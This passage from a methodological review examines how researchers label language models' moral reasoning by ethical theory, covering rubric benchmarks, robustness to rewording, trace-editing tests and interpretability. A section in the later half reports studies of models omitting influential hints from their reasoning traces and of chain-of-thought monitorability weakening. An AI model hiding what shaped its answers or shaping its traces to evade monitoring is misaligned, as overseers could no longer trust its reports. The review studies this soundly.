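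Each scenario has a rubric of at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3. In one scenario, a climber shows signs of altitude sickness just before a research team reaches the summit. Weighing the research against the climber's well-being is worth +3, while recommending that the team leave the climber behind is worth −3. The experts who wrote the rubrics were instructed not to rely on any moral theory and to include only what most good responses would contain. A second expert reviewed each rubric. A response's score is the share of the total weight it earns by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones.

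To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts grade three models' responses to 100 scenarios. The experts agreed well (a kappa of 0.75). The researchers then treated one expert's grades, picked at random, as correct and compared candidate judges against them on 7,176 decisions. They calculated macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", separately for each of the three models and for the adviser and agent scenarios, and kept each judge's lowest result. GPT-5 scored highest, with 77.5 out of 100, and cost $156. The researchers chose GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.3 and cost $1.91.

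Taking the lowest result is a good safeguard against a judge that does badly on one model's style. But 76.3 is less impressive when compared with how well the experts agreed with each other. If a judge and an expert say "met" equally often, a macro-F1 of 0.763 is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.53. The judge's overall agreement must have been higher than its worst result, but it was probably below the experts' 0.75.

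The main results cover the reasoning traces of 14 models, or summaries of the traces where the developer hides the full text. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about integrating considerations logically. (The paper's text gives 41.5%, but its figures for the 14 models average 47.9%.) The largest model in a family usually did not score highest, and scores barely correlated with results on mathematics and coding tests.

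A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, is closer to labelling by theory. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Benthamite act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlonian contractualism (based on what people can justify to each other) and Gauthierian contractarianism (based on mutual advantage).

The prompt tells the model which theory to use, and experts wrote the rubric in that theory's terms. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology, 64.8% on utilitarianism, 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism. Chiu and colleagues describe this as partiality towards the first two theories.

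"Partiality" is too strong a word, because the scores measure how well a model follows an instruction to reason as a Kantian, not whether it would do so unprompted. Each theory also had its own scenarios and rubrics, so the criteria for virtue ethics may have been harder to meet. The researchers controlled for differences between models in their statistical test, but not for how hard each theory's criteria were to meet. They also report no separate check of the judge on the theory rubrics.

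### Rewriting the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that models scored poorly on MoReBench partly because the rubrics were too specific. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote the ones that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites. This changed 44% of the criteria. When the original judge rescored the same responses, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

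The complaint seems fair. One criterion required a response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice, which a good answer could easily leave out. MoReBench provides further evidence, because experts' traces for 30 scenarios, which were meant to be high-quality, averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

But the rewriting also made the test much easier. The new therapist criterion requires an answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating, which almost any relevant answer would do. The five models that Zhu and Lazar examined in more detail scored 94% to 97% on the changed criteria, up from 52% to 59%. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, ranked above Claude Sonnet 4. The new scores are good evidence that the old rubrics penalized reasonable answers, but weaker evidence that the models reason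 well.

The 44% figure also comes from language models' judgments. On 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the human criteria, Gemini 43% and Kimi K2.5 30%. The three agreed in rejecting only 24%. All three did rate the human rubrics as less general than those written by any of 14 models. Across the human and model rubrics, pairs of judges agreed on 75% to 85% of criteria, but their pass rates imply kappas of only about 0.30 to 0.46. Zhu and Lazar report no human coding of a sample, which would have helped show which judge was most accurate.

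They also used GPT-5.4 mini to label the criteria that appeared only in the human rubrics or only in the models' rubrics. It sorted them into eleven moral categories, including consequences, duties, care, virtue and practical wisdom. Consequences were the main category for 36% of the human-only criteria and 15% of the model-only ones. Practical wisdom or framing was the main category for 21% and 45%, respectively.

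Under one rule in the prompt, effects on a relationship count as consequences, and care applies too only if the criterion specifically concerns caregiving or repairing a relationship. The study lists 132 criteria under "relationship or trust effects", many of which would count as care under Nona Lyons's scheme. The rule is reasonable, and stating it is better than leaving the choice to the judge, but a low count for care is partly a result of the prompt.

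Zhu and Lazar report no validation of these labels by human coders or a second model. Their three-judge comparison tested only whether criteria were general enough. They acknowledge that the labels may inherit GPT-5.4 mini's biases and offer sample criteria for readers to assess, but they print the samples without their labels. The prompt also included whether each criterion came from a human or a model. If GPT-5.4 mini is more likely to label a criterion as consequentialist when the prompt attributes it to a human, this could have produced some of the difference between the two groups. Relabelling the criteria without that line would be an easy way to check.

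### Sixteen models name a theory

Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, asked models to name ethical theories directly. They want software that can learn a user's ethical preferences, and tested whether language models could interpret moral situations for it. They gave 16 models 30 short scenarios, such as a freelancer illegally downloading software to finish an urgent job. For each scenario, they asked which theory applied best (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics), whether the action was acceptable under that theory, and why. Three ethicists answered the same questions. The temperature was set to 0.2 for most of the models accessed online.

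On average, 73.3% of the models chose the most popular theory for a scenario, and 86.7% gave the more popular verdict. If 16 models picked at random, these averages would still be about 46% for theories and 60% for verdicts. The models clearly agreed more than they would by chance, but their agreement is less impressive than it first appears.

The chance level is even higher for three ethicists, at an average of 63%. The researchers report that the ethicists' figures were often around two-thirds, which they interpret as legitimate pluralism among experts. That may be right, but with figures so close to chance, the ethicists' labels could hardly serve as a standard for judging the models.

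In individual scenarios, the theory label was only loosely tied to the verdict. When someone helped a postal clerk hand out queue numbers, every model and every ethicist approved. Only seven of the 16 models chose utilitarianism, their most popular theory, while two of the three ethicists chose virtue ethics. The paper later says that all the models agreed on the theory in this scenario, but its own figures contradict this.

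After excluding outliers, Migliarini and colleagues also checked 180 of the models' explanations by hand and found that over 90% fitted the theory the model had named. This is evidence that the answers were internally consistent, but the explanations were post hoc, so they don't show what led to the choice.

The researchers stress that agreement doesn't make a label correct, yet they suggest that software could handle scenarios with high agreement and refer the rest to people. This would work only if models rarely made the same mistake. The sixteen models learned from similar texts, so their judgments aren't independent, and they could all associate returning a lost wallet with duty because textbooks do. Their agreement shows that the label doesn't depend much on which model a researcher uses.

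Disagreement is more useful, because it can identify cases where the question has no single answer. Fifteen models condemned the illegal download, but the most popular theory got only six of the 16 choices, the fewest possible with three options. One of the ethicists made the same point about a small donation to Wikipedia, writing that "all theories could apply with different reasons".

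## Testing whether a label holds beyond the coded text

Even if every rater gives the doctor's answer the same label, they have agreed about only one text. To describe the model, a researcher also has to test whether the label holds under rewording and in new dilemmas, whether the stated reasons affect the verdict, and whether the label predicts the model's choices in cases that nobody has coded.

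The original answer doesn't earn a theory label under the codebook, so take the version that ends by saying that the danger to the partner outweighs the promise and the damage to trust. Its deciding reason is an outcome, but a utilitarian could have written it, and so could Ross, for whom promises matter in themselves. The two theories lead to different predictions once the facts change:

| Version of the case | Utilitarian | Ross |
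|---|---|---|
| Serious infection, a promise, some risk to trust | Warn | Warn |
| Mild infection; an anonymous warning would do slightly more good than harm, and nobody could trace it | Warn | Keep the promise |
| The same, but the patient has released the doctor from the promise | Warn | Warn |
| Mild infection; news of the warning would stop many patients from seeking treatment | Keep the promise | Keep the promise |

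Only the second version separates the two theories. The third checks whether the promise made the difference, since a model that rejects anonymous warnings in general would refuse there too. The fourth checks whether damage to trust can change the verdict. A utilitarian with a firm rule of keeping confidences would also keep the promise in the second version, so the researcher should add that the doctor knows this rule does more harm than good in such situations.

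### Four sources of variation

Before changing the facts, the researcher needs to know how much the answers vary when the facts stay the same. Suppose each answer's score is the percentage of its reasons that are outcomes. Several models answer many dilemmas, each in several wordings, and answer each wording several times. The researcher can then separate four sources of variation:

1. **Sampling:** how much a model's scores differ when it gets exactly the same text again.
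2. **Wording:** how much its average scores differ between wordings of one dilemma, beyond what sampling would produce.
3. **Dilemma:** how much its averages differ between dilemmas, beyond what wording and sampling would produce.
4. **Model:** how much the models' overall averages differ, beyond all of these.

If every model gets the same texts, a dilemma that draws outcome reasons from all of them doesn't distort the comparison. The trouble comes from models reacting differently to particular dilemmas and wordings. Suppose the variance from lasting differences between models is 4, from their reactions to particular dilemmas 8, from their reactions to particular wordings 4, and from sampling 4. Lasting differences then account for this share of the variation in the models' average scores:

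4 ÷ (4 + 8 ÷ dilemmas + 4 ÷ texts + 4 ÷ answers)

Here "texts" means the total number of wordings across all dilemmas. With one answer per model, the share is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. Collecting 100 answers to the same text raises it only to 0.25. Spreading those 100 answers over 20 dilemmas, with five wordings each, raises it to 0.89. A study that puts one famous dilemma to each model a hundred times therefore provides information mostly about that dilemma.

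For the doctor's case, the researcher could tell the story in the third person, mention the danger before the promise, or add that it was raining. New dilemmas could keep the same structure but give the secret to a lawyer, a teacher or a friend.

### Rewording and irrelevant details

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they behaved badly, to separate the effects of wording from those of sampling. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the posts. It made surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, and retold each story in the first and third person without the forum's vocabulary. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged that all kept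 the central conflict.

The first column below gives the percentage of posts on which three identical runs did not all produce the same verdict. The others give the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| | Identical runs disagree | Surface edit | Retelling | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
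| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of surface edits are largely within the models' own noise. That isn't true of GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed after edits almost twice as often as its runs disagreed. The noise figure is also too high for this comparison, because it counts any disagreement among three runs, while a changed verdict is one new answer that differs from the majority of those three. Asking the same question again would change fewer verdicts than the first column suggests, so small edits probably do have a modest effect.

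Retelling the forum posts in the first person changed 21.3% of verdicts, and retelling them in the third person changed 27.3%. The researchers attribute these changes to narrative perspective, but forum posts are normally in the first person already. Most of the effect probably comes from something both retellings changed, such as the forum's vocabulary and its closing question.

In the last column, the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, and 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed. The last two columns come from 100 posts with equal numbers of the four verdicts. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was the most stable. The table therefore somewhat overstates the effect of changing the instructions relative to the effect of changing the story.

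With no instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which a language model then converted into verdicts. Of these verdicts, 55% differed from the originals. However, when two people classified the advice in a sample of 100 responses that included extra ambiguous ones, they agreed on only 66%. Some of the 55% is therefore disagreement about how to classify the advice.

Reasoning at length didn't make verdicts stable. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Verdicts agreed across instructions 37.9% of the time in dilemmas where the traces always included some rechecking, compared with 76.2% where they never included any. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the instability, but a verdict can still be unstable when the trace looks careful.

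In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short passages that should make no moral difference, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They used ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative passages, and measured how much they changed the probability that a model gave to each option. When both options broke some moral rule, the probability changed by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

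In their most striking result, negative passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the right answer in clear-cut cases by almost 30 points compared with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, though, negative ones lowered it by no more than 9 points in any model, so at least two thirds of Llama's drop came from adding any passage at all, whatever its mood. Mood mattered much more in a different test, where models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 53 points higher with negative passages than with neutral ones.

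Most of these models were very small, and the effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the only large one. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. In one trace, Qwen3 4B treated an untidy roommate as a clue to what the user would do, since it might mean the user was in a bad mood. The model seems to have been predicting a choice instead of recommending one, which is a reason to check how it interpreted the question before labelling its answer.

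On 250 posts from the same Reddit forum, the passages changed verdict probabilities by up to 28 points on average, but the moral foundations in the models' explanations did not change significantly. This is the most useful result for theory labels because it means a label based on the explanations can look stable while the verdicts change.

### Testing the stated reasons

If the verdict changes when the patient releases the doctor from the promise, the promise affected the verdict. But the model may not have used the promise in the way its reasoning trace describes. A trace can also leave out something that affected the verdict.

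*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, tested for such omissions by putting hints into multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged some kinds of hint much less often than others, and the rate was lowest (35.5%) for what Young calls consistency hints.

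These rates depend on who or what does the rating. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a researcher who codes only the final answer could miss a consideration that appears in the trace.

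The results show that a trace can omit something that affected the answer, which fits the earlier finding that models often denied having followed a nudge in moral dilemmas. However, a multiple-choice question with a planted hint is very different from the doctor's request for advice, and a trace that omits one influence may still describe the others correctly.

A more direct test is to edit the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions: whether a model needs its written reasoning, which researchers test by removing steps, and whether the reasoning constrains what follows, which they test by inserting errors. As its subtitle states, the role of the trace depends on how difficult the task is. For the doctor's case, the researcher could use both methods:

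1. Take a trace that stops just before the verdict, and have the model complete it 100 times.
2. Delete the sentence about the harm to the partner and have the model complete the trace another 100 times.
3. Put the sentence back, but change "serious harm" to "a mild illness", and repeat.
4. As a control, make edits of the same length to a sentence that shouldn't matter.

Suppose the model recommends warning the partner 90 times with the original trace, 88 times after the deletion and 45 times after the change to "a mild illness". The sentence can then affect the verdict, but the model doesn't need it, probably because it can get the same information from the question. If all the counts stayed near 90, the label would describe a sentence with no detectable effect on the advice. These edits produce traces that the model might never have written, so the results should only support what the researcher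 finds by changing the question.

Newer models may make the problem worse. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that better pretraining improves reasoning without a written trace, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring through traces to become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team anticipated.

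Training can also make traces more informative about the model's own output. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewards traces for this, and it made them more relevant to the final answer and more consistent with it. Labels on such traces should predict verdicts better, though a trace could still predict a verdict without being the reason for it.

Researchers should therefore treat a trace's label as a description of the text alone until they have tested the reasons in it. That description can still be useful because people act on what they read. The doctor may repeat the model's reasons to the patient or use them to justify breaking the promise, however the model reached its verdict. Coding the text could also reveal omissions that many doctors would miss, such as a model's advice regularly leaving out the promise. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study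 of people reading models' moral reasoning, found that readers noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they found an error.

### Predicting choices in new cases

To test prediction fairly, the researcher needs to assign the label before seeing the model's choices. Raters code the model's answers to a first set of dilemmas. Someone else writes new dilemmas, and a philosopher who hasn't seen the model's answers records what each theory would recommend. The model responds to the new dilemmas only after these steps are complete.

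Overall accuracy can make a useless label look good. Suppose the model recommends a warning in 80 of 100 new cases about confidentiality, and the utilitarian label predicts 82 of its choices correctly. Always guessing "warn" would have been right 80 times. Suppose also that the utilitarian and Rossian predictions agree in 70 cases, and that 66 of those predictions are correct. The utilitarian label is then right in only 16 of the 30 cases where the two differ. This is about as good as tossing a coin, so the label's overall accuracy is almost no evidence about which theory fits the model.

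Researchers should also compare the label with a simpler predictor based on the considerations themselves, such as how the model's choices changed in the first set when the infection became milder. Rationales did better than theory headings in Samway and colleagues' study, but only within one set of dilemmas, so the result doesn't show which would predict better in new ones.

Some choices will be hard to predict under any label. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models about 200 dilemmas 15 times each and measured how much the verdicts varied. Dilemmas with more varied verdicts were more likely to get a different verdict when rewritten, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model. Researchers can therefore identify unsettled cases in advance by asking the same question several times. In those cases, the label should predict how often the model recommends a warning rather than a single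 answer.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a label's counterpart in a model's internal activity. The framework probes discussed earlier might have been detecting particular words. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested for a similar problem in components that other researchers would call moral. Such a component might respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct against a norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

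They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs differ by a non-moral norm, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. A third kind describes good and bad situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. A pair stayed in the study if it met three conditions that the researchers had fixed in advance:

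- At least four of the five raters chose the intended phrase as the better one.
- At least four saw the intended kind of standard: moral, non-moral or none.
- The median moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the others.

This left 227 pairs, of which 80 were moral, 107 involved other norms and 40 were descriptive. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.977 for judging which phrase was better and 0.851 for assigning one of the three kinds of standard. Both are excellent, but the phrases were short and the authors wrote them to be clear. The doctor's case, where a promise, a professional rule and a danger all matter, might well have failed the second condition.

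The researchers then tested attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each pair, they copied one head's output from the better phrase into the model's processing of the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. They had already chosen ten heads in each model that seemed related to morality on an earlier set of pairs.

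Those heads were just as important for other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs with other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it ended in "is" (0.84 to 0.96). Removing the ten heads also weakened the models' judgments on 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. The difference between their judgments of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% after removing ten random heads. The heads are therefore important for moral judgment but not specific to it. They may not be specific to norms either. When the prompt omitted "morally", they were equally important for phrases about something good or bad happening to a person, which don't involve judging anyone's conduct.

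Another method picks out "features", recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. In one small Llama model, 91 features that seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to the word "morally". Their average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced the final "morally" with "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they added "morally" at the end.

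The models did represent the difference between kinds of norms. After five examples, every model chose the same standard as the raters, from five options, for 81% to 92% of prompts. The researchers also removed or replaced the internal direction for the moral category in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all. These results are compatible with those of *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which found that each foundation has its own direction. A model can represent what kind of concern is at stake and still reach its verdict mostly through mechanisms it uses for all kinds of evaluation.

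Liga and colleagues' controls would suit a study that compares ethical theories, though theirs didn't. A researcher who finds a "deontological" feature should test it on sentences that contain the word "duty" but describe no obligation, such as "The duty-free shop is closed", and on promises that avoid words such as "duty" and "promise". If the feature responds only to the first kind, it detects the word "duty" rather than obligation. A feature that passes both tests might still respond to any rule, including a rule of etiquette.

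### Performance and competence

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues doubt that good answers alone can show moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes their distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A test of acceptable answers has what they call a facsimile problem, because a model could imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. The doctor's case resembles many discussions in medical ethics, so a model could give good advice by reproducing their usual conclusions.

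*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties with language models. Moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, including non-moral ones, so a model that succeeds in one case may fail in another that differs by a single detail. Models can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If they do, a single theory label may describe only the perspective a particular prompt brought out.

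Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, put more weight on behaviour. They define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and test it by having models identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgment and recognize when information is missing. On this definition, a model that does all of this well across varied cases has shown moral competence, and there is no further question about whether its reasons were really its own.

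Zhu and Lazar accept that deep philosophical questions remain about performance and competence, but think recent papers have overstated the evidence that models reason badly. When models wrote rubrics for moral cases, they covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human rubrics. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters, but weaker evidence that those considerations would guide a model's own verdict, because a model can list relevant points without acting on any of them.

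The two sides disagree less about what to test than about what to call the result. A model that had only learned the usual conclusion about confidentiality would probably give the same advice even if the patient released the doctor from the promise or the infection became trivial. If its verdicts instead varied with the promise, the risk to trust and the size of the harm across hundreds of new cases, it would be reasonable to call its advice on confidentiality Rossian, whatever mechanism produced the pattern. Haas and colleagues' objection would apply again if a hospital then used the model to allocate organs, because those cases would not show that the pattern extends to organ allocation.
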